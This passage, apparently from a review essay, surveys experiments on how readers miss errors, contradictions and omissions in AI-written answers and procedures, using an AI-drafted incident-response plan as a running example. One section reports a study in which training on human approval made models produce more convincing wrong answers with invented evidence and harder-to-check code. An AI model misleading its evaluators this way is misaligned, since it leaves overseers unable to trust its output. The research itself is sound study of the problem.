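| Near-zero result never stated in the write-up | not present | 0 | 0 of 20 |

Overall, readers caught 54 of a possible 160, or about a third. Ma and colleagues emphasise the difference between the first five defects, which a reader can see in the text itself, and the last three, which a reader can find only by checking a claim against its evidence. Readers caught 51% of the first kind and 5% of the second.

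That comparison is a little unfair, because the first five defects were in both documents, so readers had two chances to catch them. In the notebook alone, the rates were 28% and 5%. The gap is large in both comparisons, and its true size probably lies between them, because some readers may not have repeated in the notebook corrections they had already made in the plan.

In the first of the two defects that nobody caught, the notebook's text described a cleaning step that the code did not contain, and the code selected three columns of data that it never used. In the second, the correlations between Copilot use and working habits were about −0.005, which means there was practically no relationship. The interpretation underneath explained what a high or negative correlation would mean but did not mention that the analysis had found neither. To catch this, a reader had to compare the interpretation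 with the numbers.

These two defects resemble the contradiction between 30 and 90 days in the server example. The results suggest that readers rarely make the comparisons needed to catch such errors, even between passages that are close together, although the server contradiction looked like the easiest of the five errors because catching it takes only attention. Unlike that contradiction, these defects also require some statistics to interpret −0.005 and some programming to compare text with code. But lack of knowledge is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because eight of the 20 readers were experts and none of them reported either defect.

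A pretest reported in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) points the same way. Before using a software specification containing errors in an experiment on groups of AI agents, Fukui gave it to a programmer and two clinical psychologists to gauge how hard the errors were to find. One paragraph required the system to process data within a second and also to save it in a batch once every 24 hours. None of the three clearly identified the contradiction, although the programmer raised a related concern. With so few readers, the result is only an illustration.

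The defects in second and third place are both omissions. The analysis left out other measures of Copilot use, and it left out seniority. Twelve of 20 readers caught each omission, whereas Virk and Liu's participants rarely noticed what was missing. One likely reason is that Ma and colleagues gave readers a list of the relevant columns, including seniority and the other measures, so they could see which ones the analysis did not use. The marketing staff had to think of the missing variables themselves. If that explanation is right, a good checklist could make many omissions in a response plan easier to catch, but only if it includes the missing step. CISA's containment and recovery checklists would not help with the active sessions in step 4.

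The exact rates call for some caution. A single researcher marked the answers and gave credit only for what participants wrote down, so a reader who noticed a defect but thought it too minor to mention would count as having missed it. A few of the defects, such as the choice of a bar chart, are partly matters of taste. There is also no count of false alarms.

### How much depends on expertise

Lack of specialist knowledge may not explain all these misses, since all eight experts and all 12 novices missed two of the planted defects. Ma and colleagues do not break down the results for each defect by expertise, but the totals show the minimum number of novices who caught the most visible ones. Even if all eight experts caught the top three, at least six novices must have caught the most visible defect, and at least four must have caught each of the next two.

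The main part of the same study, which came before the review, gives a more direct comparison. Participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, using an AI agent (GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in 2026). The dataset didn't record who had left, so they had to invent a stand-in. Without guidance, the agent tended to create a circular one. For example, it might label people who worked long hours as likely leavers, then train a model to predict that label from their working hours. Such a model can score above 90% without providing any information about who actually leaves.

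Fifteen participants got as far as training a model, and 11 of them built a circular one without noticing. This happened to seven of the nine novices who trained a model (78%) and four of the six experts (67%), but the groups are too small for that difference to be meaningful. Only two participants in the whole study recognised the circularity or deliberately avoided it, and both were experts who worked as data scientists. So expertise may well be necessary to see this kind of error, but most of the experts who built a model missed it too.

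Experts also scored higher on questions about their understanding of what they had built, averaging 51% compared with 22% for novices. No novice scored above 60%. Four of seven experts could explain which data their model used, compared with one of ten novices. However, expert scores varied widely, with three of the eight experts scoring zero, and a *t*-test on the published averages gives a *p*-value of about 0.12. The difference is plausible, and large if it is real, but the study is too small to establish it.

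The experts with low scores had left most of the work to the AI. One of them handed the task to three sub-agents, chose not to look at their intermediate reasoning, and ran out of time before reading the result. Across all participants, those who stayed more involved understood more (a rank correlation of 0.73). The effect of involvement is hard to separate from that of expertise, since experts were more likely to break the task into parts and question what the agent produced. Staying involved also meant getting less done. The participants with higher understanding scores finished 30% of the required work on average, and the others finished 76%. Someone responding to a break-in may feel unable to give up that much progress for a better understanding.

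Careful reading does not always make up for missing knowledge. Two of the novices read the agent's output closely, one of them almost line by line, and both still produced models with serious faults. One said while reading, "I don't understand it and cannot really pick out issues". Readers can also miss details for reasons other than a lack of data science knowledge. Eight participants, including three experts, could not say afterwards whether the dataset recorded who had left, although the task sheet had told them that it did not.

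Of the three readers in Fukui's pretest, a programmer and two psychologists, only the programmer flagged code that inserted user input directly into a database query, which would let an attacker read or change the data. All three raised concerns about the part of the specification in which the system tracked employees' behaviour and buried the way to opt out. Three readers are too few to generalise from, but the example shows why what non-experts catch depends on the error. The psychologists could not have recognised the dangerous query just by reading more carefully, because that required programming knowledge. They needed none to object to the tracking.

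Scepticism does not seem to substitute for knowledge either. In the study by Ma and colleagues, people who trusted AI more were more confident in their results (a rank correlation of 0.68), but trust had no clear relationship with the quality of their work. In *You Know Why, but Still Rely* (Roch, Sievers and colleagues, 2026), 139 people with security knowledge had an AI's help in deciding which internet domains to block, with or without explanations of its advice. The explanations lowered their trust but did not improve their decisions. These results, along with the participants who distrusted a chatbot but still opened the firewall ports, suggest that making readers more suspicious will achieve little unless they can also tell which steps to suspect.

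Expertise and examining the work therefore both matter. A reader without the relevant knowledge is very unlikely to find certain errors, probably including the restart before the memory copy if the reader looks nothing up. But experts miss many of the same errors when they do not examine the work, so asking one to glance over a plan may add less protection than it appears to. Non-experts could also catch a good share of the errors they miss.

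Expertise probably matters more for repairing an error than for finding it, and repairs can be slow even for experts. In *Beyond the Syntax* (2026), security experts assessed AI-written rules for detecting attacks in network traffic, and most thought the rules would take a lot of effort to make usable. One said an engineer would have to research the vulnerability "from the ground up" before starting to fix the rule.

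## How errors go unnoticed in a long procedure

Even experts miss errors that they have the knowledge to catch, partly because of how people read. Readers build up a picture of what the text describes and check that each new sentence roughly fits it, rather than testing the sentence against everything they know. If the fit is slightly off, they often adjust the sentence or the picture without noticing. This works well for most texts, where most slips are harmless, but badly for a response plan in which one wrong word can lead someone to destroy evidence.

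Psychologists have studied these failures since about 1980, mostly with single sentences and short paragraphs. None of the experiments below used a procedure that somebody was about to carry out.

### A wrong word in a familiar sentence

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson documented this *Moses illusion* in 1981. Büttner's *Moses and the Ark* (2002) tabulates their experiments and two decades of follow-ups. In the first experiment, readers saw one question at a time on a screen and missed the wrong name 52% of the time. When Erickson and Mattson turned the questions into statements for readers to judge, the figure fell to 27%. The first experiment used only four such questions, and most later experiments found rates between about 25% and 40% for ordinary versions. In both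 of these 1981 experiments, the researchers checked that readers knew the right answer, so readers who missed the error failed to use knowledge they had.

According to *The Moses illusion*, the best-supported explanation is that people check a sentence in two passes. The first only looks for a possible mismatch, and a more careful second pass happens only if the first finds one. Moses is similar enough to Noah to get through the first pass, since both are Old Testament figures who received commands from God involving water. If Nixon is named instead, the first pass catches the mismatch and the illusion disappears. Shafto and MacKay (2000), in *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions*, extended the idea to names that sound alike. By Büttner's figures, people responded correctly to 91% of questions with an unrelated name, 70% of those with a name of similar meaning, and 51% of those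 with a name similar in both meaning and sound.

Readers can also miss a wrong word when it fits the surrounding topic. Barton and Sanford (1993, in Büttner's table) asked people where to bury the survivors of an accident. Depending on the version, 26–46% noticed the problem when the accident was a plane crash and 73–93% when it was a bicycle crash. Burial fits a plane crash so well that many readers never considered whether the people were dead. Fewer than one in five noticed when the question was where to bury the injured.

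"Restore the server from the most recent backup" may get past a reader in the same way. Backups belong in a recovery plan, and phrases like "most recent" usually come before the word. A reader who knows that the intruder may have been inside for weeks can still accept the step. But the illusion only explains misses by people who have the relevant knowledge. It fits the marketing staff who overlooked holidays when judging an AI's account of sales peaks. It doesn't explain why an office manager who has never heard that a restart clears memory would miss the error in step 2.

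Studying the relevant facts beforehand helps people notice wrong names only slightly. In a 1991 study by Reder and Kusbit, people who studied the facts just before the questions answered faster and got more answers right, but they still missed wrong names 31% of the time, compared with 35% for people who hadn't studied. Asking people to be careful helps somewhat more. In a Dutch experiment by van Jaarsveld, Dijkstra and Hermans, the miss rate was 18% when the instructions stressed accuracy and 33% when they balanced accuracy and speed.

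An error's position in the sentence also matters. When Baker and Wagner asked people to underline false information in short paragraphs, readers caught 80% of the false information in main clauses and 69% of that in subordinate clauses. If step 5 of the server plan began "Because the log service keeps records for 90 days, leave the export until the server is back in use," the wrong figure would be in a subordinate clause and probably harder to notice.

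### Two statements that conflict

Catching the contradiction between 30 and 90 days takes only attention, but the two figures are pages apart. In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) tested a much easier version, with the conflicting sentences next to each other. They gave 94 psychology students three texts each, on the Black Death, currency devaluation, and politics in the media. In two of the three, the last sentence contradicted the one before it. For example, one sentence described erratic changes in voters' opinions and the next explained why those opinions were stable.

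The conditions favoured the students, who knew that the texts could contain contradictions and that finding them was part of the task. They practised on a marked example and had no time limit. To get credit, they had to identify both contradictory sentences and explain the conflict.

Half of the students read only the final paragraph of each text, and half read it after two introductory paragraphs. The researchers also varied the wording of the last sentence. In one version it referred back to something supposedly already established ("this stability"). In the other it presented the same idea as a new conclusion ("thus stabilizing political opinions"). The number of students who found the contradiction was:

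| Length of text | Last sentence refers back | Last sentence adds a conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | 42 of 47 (89%) | 32 of 47 (68%) |
| Three paragraphs | 30 of 47 (64%) | 18 of 47 (38%) |

Adding two harmless paragraphs at the start was therefore enough to make students miss many contradictions at the end. Students with the longer texts had a false alarm rate of 19% on the last two sentences of the error-free texts, slightly higher than the 15% for the shorter ones, so they weren't simply more reluctant to object. The failures were spread across students about as expected by chance, so a careless minority doesn't explain the result either.

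Glenberg and colleagues explain the effect of wording by what the reader does next. On reading "This stability", the reader looks back for the stability in question and finds the opposite. When a conclusion is presented as new, the reader has nothing earlier to match it to and just adds it to the picture. If this is right, contradictions are easy to miss in procedures, because most steps introduce a new action or fact and seldom refer back to an earlier one. The office manager reads that the log service keeps records for 90 days and has no reason to turn to page 2, as they would if the step said "within the retention period given on page 2".

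Many students who missed a contradiction still felt they had understood the text. In the hardest condition, 24 of the 47 missed it and rated their understanding 3 or 4 out of 4. Glenberg and colleagues suggest that readers assume they understand until something signals otherwise, such as an unfamiliar technical term. A security plan contains many terms that are unfamiliar to a non-expert, most of them in correct steps. These terms therefore prompt doubt mostly about correct steps, while "keeps them for 90 days" is in plain English and prompts none. Knowing more about a subject may not make confidence a better guide. In *Inexpert calibration of comprehension*, Glenberg and Epstein had students of physics and music theory read texts in both fields. The more expertise students had in a field, the less their confidence matched their performance on questions about it.

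The main experiment didn't vary the distance between the conflicting sentences. Two unpublished pilots that Glenberg and colleagues describe are closer to the server example. Students read a 1,600-word introduction to a topic in the psychology of perception, about as long as a response plan of several pages. A highlighted passage near the end contradicted something implied by the earlier text. In the first pilot, 92% of the 24 students were fairly or very certain that they understood this passage. In the second, 95% were, and no one noticed the contradiction. Interviews afterwards found no one who had noticed it without saying so. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the instructions didn't mention contradictions, the conflict was with an inference rather than a stated fact, and fewer than half of the students in the second pilot felt sure that they understood the middle of the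 text.

Distance should make a conflict harder to notice mainly because the first figure is harder to recall. To catch this one, the office manager has to remember the 30 days, think of them on page 6, and realise that both figures describe the same log service. *What causes children's failures to detect inconsistencies in text* tested 80 primary-school children and then another 30, and found that misses had more to do with incomplete recall of the inconsistent information than with difficulty comparing it. Adults remember more than children, but they also read longer documents.

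Readers may also repair the conflict themselves. Otero and Kintsch (1992), in *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, gave people brief paragraphs with contradictory statements, and many failed to notice. In a later memory test, those who had missed the contradiction often recalled only one of the two statements, or neither. Others recalled both and explained the conflict away. Otero and Kintsch explain these results with a computer model in which readers hold too strongly to their overall interpretation or to what they already believed. An office manager could likewise explain away the conflict by deciding that 30 days is the standard period and 90 days the period for security incidents, which is a sensible reading but has no support in the plan.

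A longer text may not always make errors harder to notice. Glenberg and colleagues point out that their students expected true-or-false questions, which may have encouraged them to read sentence by sentence. Introductory paragraphs might help readers who are trying to work out how the whole text fits together. Someone who draws a timeline of the break-in while reading would probably write down the 30 days and see the problem at step 5.

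### A missing step

An omission gives the reader no sentence to check. In the server example, someone who reads "Reset the password of every account that the intruder used" is likely to assume that the accounts are then secure, and so not notice that an instruction about active sessions is missing. *For the record*, a 2026 review of AI-written clinical notes, suggests that omissions are especially hard to find because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) also predicts that clinicians will miss absent information more often than visible mistakes.

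The little evidence available on people doesn't clearly support this. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, collected the published figures. The most relevant comes from a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. As Fox and colleagues relay the result, the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions, and about the same share of the objective errors. Omissions were hard to find, but so was everything else. (AI reviewers, by contrast, do much worse on omissions than on other errors.)

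Two other detection rates are higher, but they come from tasks that gave readers more help. In *CARE* (Bedi and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians read AI summaries next to the source documents and highlighted important source sentences that the summaries had left out. Fox and colleagues give the clinicians' detection rate as 50.4% and regard it as an optimistic upper bound. They also cite an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which 12 radiologists looked for missing words that could be detected from the text alone. The radiologists caught 62% on average, with individual rates ranging from 42% to 92%.

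These rates come from different tasks and can only be compared roughly, but their order fits the idea that people find omissions by comparing the text with something else. Ma and colleagues' readers, who had a list of the available data columns, also caught omissions fairly well. The clinicians were all reading in their own field, so an office manager would probably catch omissions like the one in step 4 well under a quarter of the time.

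Omissions could pose a greater risk than invented content even if readers detect both at the same rate, because omissions may be more common. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* cites a clinician review of nearly 13,000 AI-written summary sentences, which found rates of 3.45% for omissions and 1.47% for invented content. If reviewers caught the same share of each, they would miss more than twice as many omissions as inventions. It is unknown whether the ratio is similar for security procedures.

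Many omissions are only partial. When Fox and colleagues tried to delete facts completely from clinical notes, 44% of the attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact survived elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. In one test case, the examination section no longer records a finding, but the doctor's conclusions still cite it. A response plan could have the same flaw if step 7 read "Once all sessions are closed, reconnect the server" but no earlier step told anyone to close them. An alert reader would look back for the missing instruction, but a less alert one would assume that somebody had closed the sessions, and the leftover phrase would make the plan seem more complete than it was. Fox and colleagues found no published figure for how often people catch partial omissions like these.

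### Rare errors

In most of the experiments so far, errors were common. In the contradiction experiment, two of every three texts contained one. A good AI model might get only one step in fifty wrong, and errors may be harder to find simply because they are rare.

In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target and varied how often it appeared. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. This tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare is called the *low-prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that it also affects trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards, and that most attempts to reduce it have had little success. The Association for Psychological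 Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that rarity usually reduces false alarms as well as correct detections. This suggests that people give up searching sooner and demand stronger evidence before they report a target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared 60 people's searches for targets present 10% or 50% of the time and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. Some laboratory misses may also come from hasty key presses, which people can correct if they get the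 chance.

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists demonstrations of the effect only in visual searches, for things like letters, weapons and tumours. None involves reading for meaning, so applying the effect to written procedures is an extrapolation. Wandering attention and giving up early seem likely to carry over, since people do both when they read, but the size of the effect may differ. Unlike the knife a screener looks for, a wrong step has no typical appearance, and readers may miss so many errors even when errors are common that rarity makes less difference.

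If the effect carries over, experiments with many planted errors overestimate what readers catch in practice. Ma and colleagues' readers might have caught less than a third of the defects if each document had contained one defect instead of five or eight.

### The odds over 60 steps

If readers catch only a modest share of errors, a long plan can easily keep at least one, even when the model is usually right. In a hypothetical 60-step plan where each step has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70%. If a reader catches each error with probability 30%, close to the physicians' rate, and always repairs it correctly, each step has a 0.02 × 0.7 = 1.4% chance of still being wrong after review. The chance that at least one error survives is then 1 − 0.986⁶⁰, or about 57%, only 13 percentage points lower than without review.

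Changing one assumption at a time shows what would help:

| Assumption | Chance that an error survives |
|---|---|
| 2% of steps wrong, reader catches 30% | 57% |
| Reader catches 51% | 45% |
| Reader catches 91% | 10% |
| 1% of steps wrong, reader catches 30% | 34% |
| 1% of steps wrong, reader catches 15% | 40% |

A reader who spent twice as long on the plan would reach the 51% in the second row if the chance of finding an error rises with checking time as *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) assumes. That paper's model has not yet been tested on people. Under these assumptions, halving the AI's error rate helps more than doubling the reading time. This is still true in the last row, which allows for a strong low-prevalence effect, in which the reader catches half as many errors because they are half as common.

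The calculation assumes that errors are independent, and so are the reader's catches, but errors in real plans often share a cause. Suppose errors always come in groups of four, with the average number of wrong steps unchanged. Only 26% of plans then contain any error. If the reader treats every wrong step separately, nearly all of those plans still have at least one error after the review. But if finding one wrong step leads the reader to the shared cause and the other three errors, the chance that errors survive drops to about 7%. When errors cluster, asking why a step is wrong can therefore be much more useful than correcting it and reading on.

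Catches aren't independent either, which matters most when adding a second reader. Two readers who each catch a random 30% of errors would together catch 51% and reduce the risk from 57% to 45%. But some errors are hard for everyone to catch, such as the two defects that none of Ma and colleagues' 20 readers reported. If half of all errors are invisible to both readers and each reader catches 60% of the rest, each still catches 30% overall, but the second reader reduces the risk only to 50%. A third or fourth reader with the same blind spots would add even less. The calculation also leaves out missing steps, because it counts only the 60 written ones.

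## How length, confident wording and layout affect belief

The lapses described in the previous section can happen with any text. AI-written text also tends to be long, confidently worded and neatly laid out, and each feature could affect how readers judge it.

A feature such as length can change *belief*, which is how ready readers are on average to accept what they read. It can also change *discrimination*, which is how well they tell correct passages from wrong ones. Suppose the office manager thinks each correct step in the plan is 80% likely to be right and each wrong step 70% likely. If a longer version raises these figures to 90% and 80%, the manager will follow more of the correct steps and more of the wrong ones. Errors will be no easier to find, because that requires a wider gap between the two figures and the gap is still 10 points.

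When readers give probabilities like these, researchers often measure discrimination with the *AUC* (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer was rated higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC serves the same purpose as d′ but uses ratings instead of yes-or-no reports.

### Length

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 US adults to estimate the probability that AI answers to exam-style multiple-choice questions or trivia questions were correct. Each participant judged 40 answers. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, and the researchers picked questions on which the models were right only 50–63% of the time.

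Most participants had no specialist knowledge of the multiple-choice subjects. Their own answers to these questions matched the AI's 82% of the time. When they overruled the AI, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions.

The models' ordinary explanations gave readers little help in judging which answers were unreliable, with an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60. The probabilities that the models assigned internally to the same answers were more informative, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, but very little of this information reached the readers.

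In a second experiment, 179 of the participants saw explanations of three lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest responses just stated the answer and a level of certainty, as in "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." People thought an answer was more likely to be right when the explanation was longer. But the AUC, which measures how well they told right answers from wrong ones, was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statements, and the statistical test gave moderate evidence of no difference. Readers of the bare statements saw no reasoning and had to rely on their own knowledge, yet they did about as well, so the reasoning in the long explanations apparently didn't help readers judge the answers.

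A smaller experiment with a newer model hints that length might matter for discrimination too. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, gave 24 professionals from fields such as finance and healthcare 15 GPT-5 answers to critical-thinking questions. The answers ran from 42 to 150 words. In seven of them, the researchers had planted an error in the conclusion and left the reasoning before it intact. They estimated how often readers rejected each kind of answer:

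| Length of answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 29% |
| Medium | 54% | 19% |
| Long | 31% | 21% |

Readers did best with medium-length answers and couldn't tell right from wrong at all with short ones. But the 95% confidence intervals for wrong answers are wide (36–71% for medium and 17–49% for long). There were also only seven wrong answers across the three lengths, so the medium ones may have contained easier errors. I would put more weight on how often readers missed errors than on the differences between lengths, because every error was a conclusion that did not fit the reasoning just above it, and readers missed about half of them or more at every length.

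### Confident wording

In the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues also varied how sure the explanations sounded by having the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Each increase in stated certainty clearly raised readers' belief for all three models. Because the researchers assigned the wording regardless of whether the answer was right, it could not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones.

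To find out what informative wording would do, Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the judgements in which the wording matched the model's internal probability, such as "not sure" for a low-probability answer. In this subset, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than they were with ordinary explanations from the same models. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because people who doubted the AI's answer rarely knew a better one. This limitation matters less to an office manager who can call someone after noticing a problem. The result was simulated from existing data, and no group of participants used a system with matched wording throughout.

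An explanation can also sound confident without a phrase like "I am sure". In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 online workers each read one AI explanation of a moral judgement about a picture and a short scenario. The researchers had planted errors in most of the explanations and varied the tone with words such as "perhaps" or "definitely". A confident tone cut the odds that a reader reported an error by about 39% compared with a neutral tone. For example, if half of readers reported an error with neutral wording, about 38% would do so with confident wording.

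Readers' trust and their agreement with the judgement hardly changed. But wording had a large effect on belief in the other experiment, perhaps because "I am not sure" at the start of an answer is harder to overlook than a stray "perhaps", and because participants there saw all three wordings and could compare them. Asking readers how much they trust a document may not reveal that its tone has made them less critical. The 39% figure combines flawed and error-free explanations, so readers may have become less willing to object to either without getting worse at telling them apart.

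The clinical studies left open whether omissions are harder to see than other errors. In Park and colleagues' experiment, readers reported an error in 39% of the explanations with an omission, 69% of those with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail. They also reported one in 16% of the error-free explanations. The gap may be partly due to the wording of the question, because the researchers asked about "a factual or logical error" and readers may not have counted a missing step as either.

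### Explanations, sources and visible contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and sources separately. They had 308 US adults answer eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Every question came with a response from a fictional AI called Theta, which included a paragraph of explanation written by ChatGPT, three links, both or neither. Participants saw each of these four combinations once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, so Theta was right half the time. They could open the links but not search the web, and nobody told them how often Theta was right.

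| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

When Theta gave only an answer, people agreed with it more often if it was wrong than if it was right, because of how the researchers chose the questions. From 32 candidates, they kept 12 that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered correctly, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible. Kim and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to subjects people know more about, and that real systems are right far more than half the time. The changes between rows are therefore more informative than the percentages.

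Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Participants found them about as convincing either way, rating the justification 5.52 out of 7 when Theta was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, even though most participants never opened a link. The links in this experiment led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, which not every AI system provides.

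Explanations may still be worth including when the AI is usually right, because they reduce groundless doubts. Based on the rates in the table, adding explanations for readers who already have sources would give them more right answers overall if the AI is right more than about 57% of the time. But this calculation treats accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one as equally bad, and during a break-in, following one wrong step can do much more damage than hesitating over a correct one.

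Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One put Brazil's share of South America's population at more than two-thirds, then gave the figures as about 213 million out of 430 million. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. The contradictions seem to have helped readers reject wrong answers, although the researchers did not assign them at random and the topics of those three questions may have affected agreement. Even so, readers usually accepted the self-contradictory answers, though each explanation was only a paragraph long and required no special knowledge. Kim and colleagues note that contradictions may have little effect in long or complex responses, where they are harder to notice.

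Later experiments mostly agree that explanations make wrong answers easier to accept:

- *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) includes a similar task with Theta. Participants answered 67% of questions correctly when Theta was right and 25% when it was wrong, and their ratings of its justifications again did not depend on whether it was right.
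- In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged AI answers with the help of a source document. Those who also saw an AI-written explanation accepted more answers and caught fewer errors than those who had only the document.
- *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compares several kinds of explanation for answers that were right half the time. People accepted more answers when they saw the model's reasoning or a one-sided explanation. When the explanation covered both the merits and the flaws of an answer, a smaller share of the answers they accepted were wrong.

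The last result suggests that the content of an explanation matters more than whether there is one. Most AI explanations argue only for the answer given, so they don't help readers think of reasons against it.

### Layout

People may also take a clear presentation as a sign of quality. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), novices made charts with ChatGPT and rated their confidence in the results at an average of 3.7 out of 5, although the charts averaged 2.4 design flaws. Eight participants seemed to base their trust on how clear the charts looked. The study had no comparison group that saw messier charts, so it is hard to tell how much the clarity contributed.

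Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six layouts directly. Their 50 participants, recruited through university classes, read GPT-5's solutions to problems in arithmetic, logic or general knowledge. The solutions averaged about four steps. For the error-finding task, each participant saw one problem in all six layouts, some with a planted error and some without.

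| Format | Preferred by | Errors detected | Errors located | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 | 25 of 26 (96%) | 15 of 25 (60%) | 3 of 24 (13%) |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 11 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 21 of 22 (95%) | 2 of 26 (8%) |
| Several solutions and a majority vote | 0 | 43 of 46 (93%) | 30 of 41 (73%) | 13 of 104 (13%) |
| Plan first, then solution | 13 | 23 of 24 (96%) | 12 of 21 (57%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
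| Sub-questions answered in order | 11 | 24 of 26 (92%) | 19 of 21 (90%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| General template, then solution | 7 | 26 of 27 (96%) | 12 of 23 (52%) | 4 of 23 (17%) |

Five participants saw no difference in usefulness. An error counted as detected if a participant pointed to any step or said they could not tell, and as located if they pointed to the right step. The location rates cover only participants who pointed to a step.

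Lim and colleagues conclude that plain step-by-step reasoning is better for both detecting and locating errors, and that people prefer more structured formats even though these help them less. The counts support only part of this. Detection was practically the same in every format, and the lowest and one of the highest false alarm rates differ by only three responses. Preferences were also close, with 13 votes for the plan-first format and 11 for plain steps. The formats differed much more in how well participants located errors. They pointed to the right step in 21 of 22 cases with plain steps but in only 12 of 21 with a plan first. One possible reason is that a plan and its execution describe the same steps, so readers have more than one place to locate an error.

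Detection rates above 90% are far higher than those in most of the experiments so far, and the study's design probably explains much of the difference. Participants knew they were looking for errors, and the solutions were short. A reader who saw the same problem six times could also compare a flawed version with a correct one, which an office manager with a single plan cannot do.

Explicit structure also did little to help readers see which steps mattered. When asked which step was most important to the final answer, participants agreed only weakly with one another in every format. Agreement was 0.26 for the plan-first format and 0.30 for plain steps, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement.

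### Training on human approval

The way companies train models may explain why AI-generated text often raises readers' belief without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs, and developers train the model to produce outputs that would get high ratings. Steyvers and colleagues point out that people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, so this training may encourage models to write them whether or not the answer is right.

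Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect on human judges with two small models. Thirty-five experienced readers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge a program. The share of wrong outputs that they accepted rose sharply after training:

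| Task and training method | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings specific to the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. Before training, their arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves, for example by arguing first for answer A and then for B. After training, the arguments were more consistent and contained more convincing invented evidence. Training therefore removed the kind of visible contradiction that seems to have helped Kim and colleagues' participants. The wrong programs also became harder to read and more likely to pass the few simple tests the students wrote.

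There is serious doubt that normal training would have this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The system that scored the answers did not see the passages. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct. Wen and colleagues defended these limits as a realistic model of people judging with limited information.

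When Chandna and colleagues restored the full passages and switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three set-ups, without human judges. In the original experiment, people under time pressure did accept more wrong answers from those particular models after the models were trained. There appears to be no published repeat of the human experiment with a newer model, so how much this happens with current models is unknown.

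### A numbered procedure

None of these experiments used a step-by-step procedure, and most used a single answer of a paragraph or less. The following discussion of the office manager's plan is therefore an inference from their results.

Adding a reason to each step would probably make the office manager more willing to follow them all. Step 3 would seem more convincing with the words "because this loses the least work", which are true but irrelevant to whether the backup is clean. But reasons can also expose an error. The 90 days given in step 5 as the reason for delaying the log export is the only detail in that step that conflicts with page 2. Readers can therefore check a reason that includes a specific fact about the firm, whereas "this is best practice" only reassures them.

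If the changes in Kim and colleagues' table applied to each step of the plan with 40 correct steps and five wrong ones, explanations would lead the office manager to accept about four more correct steps and only 0.2 more wrong ones. With sources, the manager would accept about 2.5 more correct steps and about half a wrong step fewer. Because nearly all the extra steps accepted with explanations would be correct, the manager could easily mistake the effect of explanations for an improvement and would have little reason to suspect that they also make wrong steps more convincing.

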